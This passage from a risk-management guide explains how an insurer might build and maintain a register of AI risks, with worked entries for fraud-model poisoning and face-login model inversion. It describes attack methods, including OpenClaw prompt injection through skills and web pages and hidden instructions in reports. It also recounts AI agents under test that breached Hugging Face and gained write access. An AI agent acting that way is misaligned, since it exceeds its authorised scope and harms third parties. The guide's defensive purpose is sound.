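For Model B, the number of people affected depends mostly on how the attacker got in. An outsider working through the login might reconstruct the faces of a few chosen customers, perhaps between one and 50. Investigation and legal advice would make up most of the cost, so €20,000 to €300,000 seems a reasonable range. Someone who copies the stored embeddings could affect all 20,000 enrolled people, so this needs its own estimate:

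| Cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and a helpline, at €5 to €20 per person | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Another way to log in, at €10 to €40 per person | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| Investigation and legal advice | €100,000 | €500,000 |
| Rebuilding or retiring the model | €50,000 | €500,000 |
| Lost customers | €60,000 | €900,000 |
| Compensation and fines | €0 | €3,000,000 |
| **Total** | **€510,000** | **€6,100,000** |

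If reviewers pick the right person 60% of the time in the ten-photograph test, then after correcting for lucky guesses, about 56% of the stolen embeddings would yield a recognisable face, which is about 11,000 people. The insurer should still plan to notify all 20,000, because the thief has everyone's biometric data whether or not the reconstruction works.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach by AI model inversion at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The figure is hard to reconcile with the lack of any well-documented public case. Before using it, an analyst should find out how many breaches went into the average and what the companies meant by inversion. The average also covers companies of different sizes, so it can't replace a calculation based on 20,000 customers.

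The breach research is more useful for finding missing costs. SecureWorld reports that detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63% of the average cost, so an estimate that covers only letters and retraining is probably too low. Cybersecurity Dive quotes IBM's researchers as saying attacks on a model's behaviour expand the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". For the insurer, that could mean an outside audit before customers agree to use a face login again.

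Customers can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. The insurer can delete the old embeddings and enrol customers in a new system that computes them differently, which would make the stolen numbers useless for logging in directly. But someone with a recognisable likeness of a customer could still try it against other companies' face logins for years.

Little of that later harm would appear in the insurer's accounts, so the register should record the number of people affected and how long the harm could last, as well as the cost in euros. Otherwise, a leak that costs the insurer €510,000 would look about a quarter as serious as a €2 million fraud loss, even if it left 20,000 people with a permanent problem.

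## How to write the register entry

Each estimate must go into an entry that somebody can act on, so the insurer must first decide how much one entry should cover.

### One entry per risk scenario

If the insurer wrote an entry for every technique in MITRE ATLAS, which had about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in May 2026, its three models would need about 510 rows. Many would never apply, and the rest would be hard to estimate. For example, "Training Data Poisoning" of Model A, the fraud classifier, could mean a fraud ring filing false claims or an employee mislabelling real ones. Those events have different likelihoods and need different controls. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, similarly criticises OWASP's top-ten list for language-model applications as a collection of risks rather than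 a threat model.

A single entry called "AI risk" is too broad. Nobody can estimate its likelihood, no single manager controls it, and the insurer could never close the entry without giving up AI.

Writing one entry for each risk scenario avoids both problems. The insurer should split an entry when a different attacker, route or consequence would change the likelihood, the controls or the owner. The fraud ring and the employee therefore get separate entries. Two rings that target windscreen claims in different regions can share one, because the same controls apply to both.

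### Fields to add for AI

An entry about a model needs the usual columns, plus a record of which model version it covers and how good the evidence is.

| Extra field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data version | Build or file hash, and dates of the training data | A test of an old version may not apply to the current one |
| Access assumed | What the attacker can change, query or copy | Removing that access may close the scenario |
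| Technique | Identifier and catalogue release | Names and maturity labels change |
| Evidence | Source, date, and grades for source and claim | Readers can see when it is out of date |
| Confidence | High, medium or low, and the weakest number | A precise score may rest on a guess |
| Test results | Date, number of attempts and successes | An untested control may not work |
| Review triggers | Events that reopen the entry early | The risk may change before the planned review |
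| Expiry date | The last day anyone may rely on the score | Old estimates otherwise stay in use |

The full details of a risk won't fit in a summary table. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends keeping the assumptions, people involved, schedules and detailed plans in a linked "risk detail record". The register can then stay short enough for managers to read.

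### A complete entry for poisoning of Model A

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and priority | A-01, first of nine |
| Scenario | A fraud ring files false windscreen claims from one region. Enough get past the investigators to teach Model A to approve similar claims, and the insurer pays them until somebody notices. |
| Category | Integrity of AI models |
| Model and data version | Retraining job 14, tested on the build of 14 September 2026, with 52 weeks of claims |
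| Access assumed | The ring can file claims and see which ones the insurer pays. It can't set labels or query the model directly. |
| Technique | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), "realized", ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Evidence | Ten comparable insurers reported one attempt in four years (June 2026, B2) |
| Likelihood before response | 0.11 attempts a year (range 0.02 to 0.26), with a 23% chance of success |
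| Impact | €2.45 million on average (range €0.2 million to €6.5 million) |
| Exposure before response | €64,000 a year |
| Response | Reduce: keep linked claims out of training until an investigator has checked them, at €15,000 a year |
| Test results | 4 of 20 simulated attacks succeeded without the control (August 2026), and 1 of 20 with it (September 2026) |
| Residual risk | 13% chance of success, €36,000 a year |
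| Confidence | Low, mainly because nobody knows what share of attempts gets reported |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Review triggers | Another insurer reports poisoning, or the insurer changes how it accepts or labels claims |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Status | Control in use, owner accepts the remaining risk |

Each exposure is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the average loss, calculated before rounding. Because Model A changes every week, the version field lists both the build the testers used and the retraining job.

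If senior management tolerates an expected loss of up to €50,000 a year from one scenario, the head of claims can't simply accept a risk with an expected annual loss of €64,000.

The insurer could avoid the risk by no longer training on new claims. The model would then miss newer kinds of fraud, and if that cost €400,000 a year, avoidance would cost about six times the expected loss. The insurer could also transfer some of the risk by buying a crime policy. If the policy costs €40,000 a year and pays half of any loss, the expected payout is only €32,000 a year. A smaller company that couldn't survive a €6.5 million loss might still want it. But NIST points out that a company usually can't transfer the loss of customers' trust.

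The remaining option is to reduce the risk. A majority vote among many models is guaranteed to withstand only a few dozen poisoned records, far fewer than a ring could file. Holding back linked claims from training seems a better choice. Claims are linked if they share a bank account, phone number or repair shop, so a ring would need many more accounts, numbers and shops to get the same number of claims into training. The control saves an estimated €27,000 a year for €15,000.

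The test results are only weak evidence that the control works, because if it did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable about one time in six. Retraining is cheap, so the insurer should run a few hundred more simulations before it renews the entry. Even if the 13% is right, uncertainty about attempts alone means the residual risk could be anywhere from €7,000 to €85,000 a year. The top of that range is above management's limit, which is a good reason for an expiry date only six months away.

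A response can also create new risks. Here, it would hold back claims from a busy, honest repair shop, so the model might learn less about ordinary claims in that area. The owner should track how many claims are waiting and for how long.

### A complete entry for inversion of Model B

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and priority | B-01, seventh of nine |
| Scenario | An outsider who knows a customer's account name submits altered pictures to the face login and uses its answers to reconstruct a recognisable likeness of the customer. |
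| Category | Privacy of AI models |
| Model and data version | Supplier's network 3.2 (hash on file), enrolment photographs to 31 August 2026 |
| Access assumed | The outsider can submit pictures and see the answer, but has no copy of the network or the embeddings |
| Technique | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001), "feasible", ATLAS 2026.07 |
| Evidence | Laboratory experiments since 2015 (B1 that the attack can work). No well-documented criminal case as of October 2026. |
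| Likelihood before response | 0.02 attempts a year (a judgement), with a 56% chance of success |
| Impact | €107,000 on average (range €20,000 to €300,000), and up to 50 people who can't change their faces |
| Exposure before response | €1,200 a year |
| Response | Reduce: return only "accepted" or "rejected", at a one-off cost of €4,000 |
| Test results | Reviewers chose the right person out of ten 60% of the time when the login returned scores and 28% when it didn't (September 2026). Reconstructions made without Model B scored 10%, the same as guessing. |
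| Residual risk | 20% chance of success, about €400 a year |
| Target | 10% chance of success, about €200 a year, once attempt limits cover devices and networks (planned for January 2027) |
| Confidence | Low for attempts, medium for success |
| Owner | Head of online services |
| Review triggers | A documented criminal case, an attack that needs far fewer queries, or a new version of the network |
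| Expiry date | 30 April 2027 |
| Status | Score removed, wider limits in development |

The chances of success are the reviewers' results corrected for lucky guesses. For example, the 28% becomes (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 20%.

This risk belongs on the register because the estimate of €1,200 a year leaves out most of the harm to customers. On financial grounds alone, the insurer could accept the risk without doing anything. It might even leave the risk off the register, since NIST allows an organisation to omit risks below a minimum exposure that it sets. Management might reasonably add a rule that nobody may accept a risk to biometric data while a cheap control is available.

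Removing the score would save about €800 a year in this entry, so it would take more than five years to pay for itself. But it would also hinder an outsider who wants a picture that opens the account, a risk covered in a separate entry (B-02). Rounding the score would still give an attacker some information and benefit no one else. Retraining with differential privacy would cost much more and might offer little protection.

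The other responses suit this risk badly. Insurance could pay for letters and lawyers but couldn't make a leaked face private again. Avoiding the risk would mean replacing the login with another way to sign in, which would cost €200,000 to €800,000.

The planned limits count only towards the target. Their cost is in B-02, where they matter more.

The risk that somebody copies the stored embeddings needs a third entry, B-03. If B-01 covered copying too, removing the score would make the whole risk appear smaller than it is.

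### Spotting weak entries

| Weak wording | What is missing | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Model A could be poisoned" | An attacker | "A fraud ring files false windscreen claims" |
| "Hackers could extract data from our AI" | A system | "A customer gets Model C to repeat another customer's support ticket" |
| "Reports show that poisoning is rising" | A source and a date | "Ten insurers reported one attempt in four years (June 2026, B2)" |
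| "Mitigated by output filtering" | A test | "The filter blocked 46 of 50 attempts to extract planted tickets (3 September 2026)" |

The missing test is probably the easiest to overlook, because the control does exist. In a thesis, Karagjaur used 100 prompts from a public benchmark to try to get Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, to produce harmful material. Of the applicable prompts, 78% succeeded without the developer's safety measure and 70% succeeded with it. A register that listed the measure as "in place" would suggest far more protection than it gave in that test. Karagjaur tested only one model, so the percentages shouldn't go into anyone else's entry.

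Software can flag blank fields and old dates, but not an attacker description that is too vague to use, such as "hackers". A simple check is to have two people who didn't write the entry read it and each estimate the likelihood. If one answers 1% and the other 40%, they may have imagined different attacks. Asking what event each had in mind will show whether they did, and if so, the scenario needs rewriting.

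### Feeding the enterprise register

In NIST's scheme, each system's register feeds into an organisation's register, which feeds into one for the whole enterprise. The entries need to use the same time period, units and categories so that they can be combined, because senior managers won't read nine entries about models alongside hundreds about other risks.

Adding up the entries for a model can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single entry. Suppose Model A has residual risks of €36,000 from a fraud ring, €12,000 from stolen passwords and €9,000 from a disgruntled employee. Each is below the €50,000 limit for an entry, but together they come to €57,000. Management therefore needs a limit for each model as well, or people could get around the entry limit by splitting one risk into several entries. These figures can be added because they are expected losses. Adding worst-case losses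 would overstate the risk, since the worst cases are unlikely to all happen in the same year.

The enterprise register may also count some losses twice. In the middle estimate for Model A, €780,000 of the €2 million is extra fraud, which the company's general entry for insurance fraud may already include. The two entries should refer to each other, and only one should include the loss.

B-01 would disappear from a ranking by euros, so the summary sent to senior management should also show the harm to customers.

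### Who owns an entry

NIST distinguishes the risk owner, who is accountable for the risk, from a risk manager who runs and monitors the response. It also suggests a RACI chart, which records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. For B-01, the head of online services is accountable for everything in this simplified version:

| Task | Responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
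| Remove the score | Data science | Security, supplier |
| Limit attempts and watch the logs | Security | Data science |
| Test whether faces can still be reconstructed | Security | Data science, privacy |
| Assess the harm to customers and any duty to notify | Privacy | Security |
| Disclose what data trained the network | Supplier | Data science |

The owner should be someone who can pay for a control or switch the model off. A data scientist may understand the attack best but usually can't decide that the claims department will bear a €2 million loss. This is why the head of claims owns A-01. NIST also wants a competent assessor to evaluate the controls, and it is safer if that person didn't build them.

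A supplier can carry out tasks but shouldn't own the entry, because the insurer's customers will suffer the harm. The contract should require the supplier to disclose changes to the network, report incidents promptly and allow tests. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents also stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

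### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets specific requirements for managing these risks only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life and update it regularly. The process must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a register that measures only the company's losses wouldn't be enough.

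*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, among others. A-01 is incomplete by that standard. Holding back linked claims helps prevent poisoning, but the entry lists no way to detect or recover from an attack that gets through. The insurer could add an alarm for unusual approval rates and keep older builds of the model.

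The article also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that, like Model A, keep learning after release. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests completed and recorded robustness tests as evidence of compliance, and the test-results field could refer to these.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

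The insurer's models may not be high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that prices life and health insurance, but probably not a fraud classifier for windscreen claims or a face login that only confirms that customers are who they claim to be. A lawyer should check both, and the insurer can use Article 15 as a checklist either way.

### Standards and guidance

Three international standards are relevant, and none prescribes a particular set of columns:

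- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including documented risk assessments and an assessment of effects on people and society. A company can get certified against it.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management and builds on the general risk standard, ISO 31000.
- ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on information-security risk. It lets organisations start from events or from assets, and the event-based approach fits an entry per scenario.

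NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary and organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it, so an entry that cites the framework should include the version.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, is less settled because it was published as a preliminary draft. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The insurer could use the material on securing AI systems for its AI register and the material on AI-enabled attacks for its general one.

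NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments. NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* on the project page, because the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence". Analysts looking for US guidance should search for both names.

Different documents also define the same words differently. In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, the SANS Institute, the Cloud Security Alliance and other bodies formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to address this. They plan to agree on common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk" rather than write another framework (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The OWASP AI Exchange also has a beta taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards. It could eventually let the insurer record a control once and find the matching requirement in each standard. Until the definitions are settled, the register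 should have its own short glossary, so that the security and privacy teams mean the same thing by "risk".

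## How to keep the register current

Both of the insurer's completed entries expire in spring 2027. Before then, the supplier might deliver a new face network, or another insurer might catch a ring poisoning its fraud model. The insurer has to decide which events should reopen an entry early, and how long it can rely on each piece of evidence if no such event happens.

### Calendar reviews and event-driven reviews

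A calendar review takes place on a fixed date whether or not anything has happened, and its main weakness is delay. With quarterly reviews, a change goes unreviewed for six and a half weeks on average and 13 weeks at worst. Model A, the fraud classifier, retrains weekly, so it could learn from a new source of bad data a dozen times before the next review.

An event-driven review starts after a review trigger, an event that the risk owner named in advance. This is faster, but it only works if somebody notices the event. If the supplier of Model B's face network changes its training data without announcing it, no review starts. Gradual changes can also go unnoticed. If 100 more customers enrol in the face login every week, the total grows from 20,000 to 25,200 in a year. Entry B-03, on stolen embeddings, then understates the number of people affected by about a fifth, even though no single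 week looked unusual.

The insurer needs both kinds of review, with the calendar catching what the triggers miss. Eight triggers cover most of the changes that matter:

| Trigger | What to recheck | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Size of each group in the data, test scores | Windscreen claims from one region double |
| New data source | Who can write to it | Repair shops start filing claims directly |
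| Changed interface | What the model returns, and to whom | A developer restores Model B's score to fix a bug |
| New model version | Old test results, file hashes | The supplier replaces network 3.2 |
| Supplier's breach | Downloads, passwords and access tokens | An intruder enters a site that hosts models |
| Exploited flaw | Software versions in the inventory | CISA lists a flaw in the document search |
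| Catalogue release | Identifiers and maturity labels | MITRE relabels model inversion |
| Attack test that a control fails | Chance of success, residual risk | Simulated false claims get past the new check |

Only supplier breaches, exploited flaws and catalogue releases normally reach the insurer as threat intelligence. The insurer's staff usually know about the other changes first, so the process for approving a new data source or interface should open a review task automatically.

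Some triggers occur too often for a full review each time. Weekly retraining and monthly ATLAS releases would produce 64 reviews of A-01 a year. The training job can instead check each week's data against set limits and alert a person only when something falls outside them. It should compare the data with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week. If one region's claims grow by 5% a week, they never exceed a 10% weekly limit, but they double in about 14 weeks.

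### How evidence ages

Each entry has a single expiry date, but the claims behind its score become outdated at different rates. The limits below are judgements that an organisation should adjust to its own systems.

| Type of claim | Longest use without a check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS score | 30 days | It predicts only the next 30 days |
| Maturity label | One month | MITRE updates ATLAS monthly |
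| Suspicious network address | Three months | Attackers move on and other people take over the address |
| Test of a control | Three months, or until a new model version | The data and the attacks change |
| Incidents at other companies | One year | The count needs another year of observation |
| Cost estimate | One year | Prices, customer numbers and laws change |
| Attacker's cost in a research paper | One year | Later papers often find cheaper methods |
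| Hash of a malicious file | No limit | The same file stays malicious, though attackers may stop using it |

A-01 is valid until 31 March 2027, but the insurer tested its control on a build from 14 September 2026. By the end of March, 28 rounds of retraining will have replaced more than half of the training data. A three-month limit would require a new test in December, after a quarter of the data had changed.

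If a claim passes its limit and nobody re-examines it, the insurer has learned nothing new about attackers, so the likelihood should stay the same while its range widens. For A-01, the estimate of 0.11 attempts a year is 2 divided by 18, and both numbers include the starting assumption. To give that evidence half as much weight, the insurer halves both numbers, to 1 and 9. The estimate is still 0.11, but its 90% range widens from 0.02–0.26 to 0.006–0.33. The expected loss after the response stays at €36,000 a year, while the top of its range rises from €85,000 to nearly €110,000.

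A year without reported attempts should lower the estimate only if somebody asked about them. Suppose the insurer asks the same ten companies a year later and none reports a new attempt. At a reporting share of 20%, their ten organisation-years count as two, so the estimate falls to 2/20, or 0.10.

A separate "overdue" flag gets the owner's attention without changing an entry's rank. Some organisations might prefer to raise the overdue entry's score, but this could push a neglected minor risk above a serious one that somebody checked last week. Lowering scores automatically would be worse, especially for an attack as hard to observe as model inversion, because the entry would move down the ranking for lack of news.

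### When catalogues change

Register entries and security tools refer to attack techniques by identifier, and those references can break when MITRE revises a catalogue. MITRE publishes a major release of ATT&CK about twice a year. According to its *Version History*, the smaller releases in between mostly correct typos and data. Version 19 came out on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October.

The biggest change in version 19 was to Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding or disabling an organisation's defences. MITRE split it into Stealth, for hiding from defences, and Defense Impairment, for breaking them. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains how this affects existing references. Stealth took over Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. A few techniques moved to other tactics.

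Reusing the identifier TA0005 can cause mistakes because old references still work but mean something else. Suppose the insurer had 60 alerts a month under TA0005 before the change. If 25 of them now count as Defense Impairment, the TA0005 count drops to 35, and a manager could conclude that attacks have fallen by about 40%. Each alert in Elastic's software also keeps the label it had when it was created, so one search for TA0005 can return old Defense Evasion alerts alongside new Stealth ones.

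In MITRE's release notes, a revoked technique has a replacement, a deprecated one doesn't, and a deleted one is no longer in the data. An analyst can usually repair a link to a revoked technique by following the replacement, but must decide what to use instead of a deprecated one. Marking old links as inactive is safer than deleting them, because MITRE sometimes reverses a decision. For example, version 20 restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11.

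References are easy to repair if each one includes the catalogue, release and identifier. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes two free tools from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. ATT&CK Sync lists what changed between any two versions of ATT&CK. For example, the Center's *Data Components* page shows the changed descriptions from versions 18 and 19 side by side. The Mappings Editor takes an organisation's list of references and flags each one whose identifier, name, description or mitigations have changed.

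Those tools are for ATT&CK, so the insurer needs its own check for ATLAS. It could save the data file from each monthly release and use a script to compare the few techniques in its register between releases. Matching by name alone would have failed in September 2025, when MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The format of the release numbers has also changed, from 5.0.0 in September 2025 to 2026.07 in July 2026, so it helps to record each release's date as well as its number.

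Version 20 of ATT&CK also added AI-focused techniques, which makes overlap with ATLAS more likely. If one attack has an identifier in both catalogues, the insurer should record both identifiers in a single entry so that nobody mistakes the attack for two risks.

### The insurer's year

Suppose the insurer had an early version of its register in September 2025. Five well-known events over the next eleven months would each have given it a reason to check the entries.

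#### September 2025: maturity labels in ATLAS

When MITRE added maturity labels to ATLAS, the insurer could label the evidence in each register entry. The likelihoods stayed the same because the labels describe evidence that already existed.

The same release included 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about AI agents. One, RAG Credential Harvesting, concerns passwords in the documents a model retrieves ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). Model C, the insurer's assistant, answers questions from a shared folder, so the insurer had good reason to search that folder for passwords. Models A and B don't retrieve documents, and their entries stayed the same.

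#### October 2025: the poisoning experiment

Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, even as the training data grows. This affects the entry for poisoned support tickets. Suppose the insurer had cut the estimated chance of success from 20% to 10% when its collection grew from 50,000 to 100,000 tickets, assuming that the same amount of poison would be diluted. The finding undermines that assumption, so the insurer should restore the 20% and mark it as low confidence. The estimated number of attempts per year stays the same because the study didn't observe any criminals.

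A-01 didn't change either, because the insurer's own simulations are better evidence about Model A.

#### February 2026: the OpenClaw investigation

In its short report on the OpenClaw agent, dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) analysed four cases from the previous two weeks and identified seven new techniques. Researchers were behind all four:

- One found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and could read the passwords stored in them.
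- Others published a "skill", or add-on, with malicious instructions hidden inside.
- A third case involved a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let a malicious link take over the agent.
- The security company HiddenLayer planted lasting instructions in the agent through a web page.

The insurer had no copy of OpenClaw in its inventory, and Model C could only answer questions, so no score changed. But the report justified a new review trigger. The insurer should write new entries before making any change that lets Model C issue refunds, use other tools or keep a memory between conversations. OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, users' commands and add-on output together, with no expiry dates and no record of which to trust. The insurer could require expiry dates and such a record in any memory it builds.

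Two details in the report could mislead an analyst. The malicious skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill look trustworthy, so the figure shouldn't go into a register as 4,000 victims. MITRE also proposes using "attack maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood". Attack maturity may help a team decide which techniques to examine first, but the team can't derive a yearly rate for the register from it.

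#### April 2026: ATT&CK version 19

Suppose the insurer has an alarm that sounds when someone switches off the security software on the server that holds Model A's training data. The register lists the alarm as a control in the entry for stolen passwords, with a link to ATT&CK technique T1562.001. Version 19 of ATT&CK merged that technique into a new one, T1685.

Elastic's coverage page doesn't show custom rules that point to a deprecated technique, and other tools may have similar gaps. An analyst who doesn't see the alarm on such a page might think the control is gone and raise the residual risk score. The analyst should update the link and leave the scores alone, because the alarm still works as it did in March. A-01 and B-01 refer to ATLAS, so version 19 didn't affect them.

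#### July 2026: the breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered part of its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. An attack by AI would normally go in the general security register, but this one also belongs in the AI register because Hugging Face hosts models that other companies run.

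A customer's first concern is whether somebody altered those models. Hugging Face wrote in its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications), and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second statement is stronger because it reports a completed check. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used the weaker wording for everything, so an analyst who read only the news story would have missed the difference.

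Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had obtained permission to write to some of the company's systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code, no altered package that had reached customers, and no sign that the agents had written to a database. These findings are reassuring, but the last one covers only writes from the machines the company examined.

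Suppose the insurer downloaded Model C's base model from Hugging Face in March 2026 and recorded its hash. That copy predates the attack, so the breach couldn't have altered it. But a data scientist downloaded a newer version on 12 July to try it out. The insurer should do the following:

1. List every model, dataset and package that anyone downloaded from Hugging Face since 9 July. The list shouldn't stop at 13 July, because an altered file could stay online after the intruder had lost access.
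2. Compare each file's hash with one from somewhere else, such as an older copy or the publisher's own website. A hash on Hugging Face is weaker evidence, since someone who could replace a file there might also be able to replace its hash.
3. Ask the publisher about any change to the model's files during the attack that its public history doesn't explain.
4. Replace the insurer's access tokens and review recent activity on its account, as Hugging Face advised all users to do. A stolen token could let somebody read or replace the insurer's private models.
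5. Ask the supplier of Model B's network whether it used Hugging Face and made the same checks.

The insurer should keep the newer version out of use until the checks are complete. The entry for a tampered base model changes mainly in its controls, because the insurer now has a good reason to keep approved models on its own servers and install them only from there. The insurer could also raise the top of the likelihood range slightly, because an intruder did get some write access at a major host.

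The central estimate should stay about the same. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test they were taking, and nobody reported an attempt to poison a model. Dubach also warns that one unusual test, with some safeguards switched off, is weak evidence of how often agents will do this. A-01 doesn't change, since Model A learns from claims and doesn't depend on a downloaded model.

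The public account kept changing after the first notice. Hugging Face later clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. It also corrected its descriptions of the datasets involved and of other organisations' roles. An analyst who closed the case on 16 July would have missed the write permissions, so the register entry for a supplier's breach should stay open until the final report. Dubach labels each claim about the breach as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, and the same labels would work well in a register.

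### What to automate

Software can handle much of the routine work, such as checking expiry dates, comparing catalogue releases and matching hashes. Language models can summarise reports, suggest technique identifiers and group stories about the same event. When Hugging Face was attacked, it used language models to sort security alerts and analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company says this took hours instead of days, but its notice gives no error rates.

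Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, which also meant that passwords in the logs stayed in-house. The insurer could have the same problem with technical reports that include attack code, so it should choose and test a fallback model before an emergency.

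ATLAS now has a Knowledge Graph, which lets users explore and query the connections in the catalogue. An analyst could use it to find, for example, the case studies and defences linked to training-data poisoning. Cunningham and Dotter say that the graph will also supply information to a planned ATLAS AI agent, but they give no accuracy figures for either. The graph doesn't cover the insurer's systems, so somebody still has to connect its results to the inventory.

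*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well three language models read 350 threat reports. The models didn't perform well enough on reports of realistic length, and they were inconsistent and overconfident. Newer models may do much better, but the insurer should test them on its own reports.

For that test, the insurer should measure the share of relevant reports that the model misses, not its overall accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are relevant, and a model finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 others. An analyst then has to read only 67 reports, and the model has missed 10% of the relevant ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. A program that discarded every report would have a higher accuracy, 98%, but would miss every relevant report.

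Missed reports are also hard to find by spot checks. An analyst who rereads 100 of the 933 discarded reports has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two that matter. A better check is to add some reports with known answers to the stream and count how many the model catches.

Some errors need a person's attention even if the model is generally good:

- **Exercises recorded as attacks.** All four OpenClaw cases describe successful attacks, and a model could easily overlook that researchers carried them out.
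- **AI as tool or target.** A simple rule would send the Hugging Face breach to the general register, because AI agents carried it out.
- **Missed corrections.** A program that removes duplicates might discard an updated report because it resembles the first version.
- **Changed categories.** Elastic updates its own rules for version 19 automatically but leaves customers to decide whether each custom rule concerns hiding from a defence or disabling it.
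- **Instructions in the report.** An attacker could publish a page with hidden text that tells a language model to mark it as irrelevant.

The model should therefore only recommend changes, and it shouldn't have permission to edit scores.

### How an auditor can judge upkeep

An auditor can use four measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from publication to decision | Median and slowest time for reports that match the inventory | Quick decisions may be careless |
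| Entries with expired evidence | Entries with at least one expired claim, divided by all entries | Owners may extend dates without checking anything |
| Traceable changes | Changes that lead back to a dated source or test, divided by all changes | The source may be weak |
| Forecasts against outcomes | Average squared error of dated predictions | Easy predictions improve the result |

The first measure should be timed from the date the source publishes the report. Otherwise, an analyst who leaves a report unread for a month and then decides in an hour would be recorded as taking only an hour. Responses to later findings about the same incident should be timed separately. For the Hugging Face breach, the insurer might replace its tokens one day after the notice of 16 July but take nine days to respond to the report of 27 July.

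If two of the nine entries contain an expired claim, the second measure is 22%. The auditor should also open a few entries that appear current and ask each owner what they checked at the last renewal. To check traceability, the auditor can pick ten changes at random and try to follow each to its source. A change based on an internal test is as traceable as one based on a published report if the test record still exists.

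Forecasts are harder to judge because the main risks are rare. The chance of a year without a poisoning attempt is 90% if the rate is 0.11 attempts a year, and 99% if it is 0.01. A year without attempts therefore hardly helps to tell these estimates apart, so the insurer should also forecast events it will see more often. For example, it could estimate the chance that the supplier answers a question within 30 days, or that MITRE changes its "feasible" label for model inversion before April.

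Suppose an analyst gives three such events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the analyst's score is the average of their squares, about 0.05. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Three forecasts are too few to judge an analyst, but a few dozen could show whether the 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time.

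The number of reports processed is a poor measure because an analyst could raise it by reading five stories about the same breach, but would process fewer reports after spending a day tracing a doubtful claim. The number of techniques with a matching control is also a poor measure. In a case study of 144 detection rules, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that links to ATT&CK don't by themselves show how deep or good the coverage is.

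No published study seems to show whether keeping an AI risk register closely up to date reduces successful attacks or losses. Such a study would be difficult, because attacks on models are rare and organisations with careful registers probably have better security in other ways. The insurer can at least record what it did as a result of each review. During the year described above, it searched the shared folder for passwords, replaced its access tokens and checked its downloads, while most of the other changes affected only the register. If a year of reviews leads to no change in a control, a budget or a test, the insurer should probably review less often and spend the time on attack tests.
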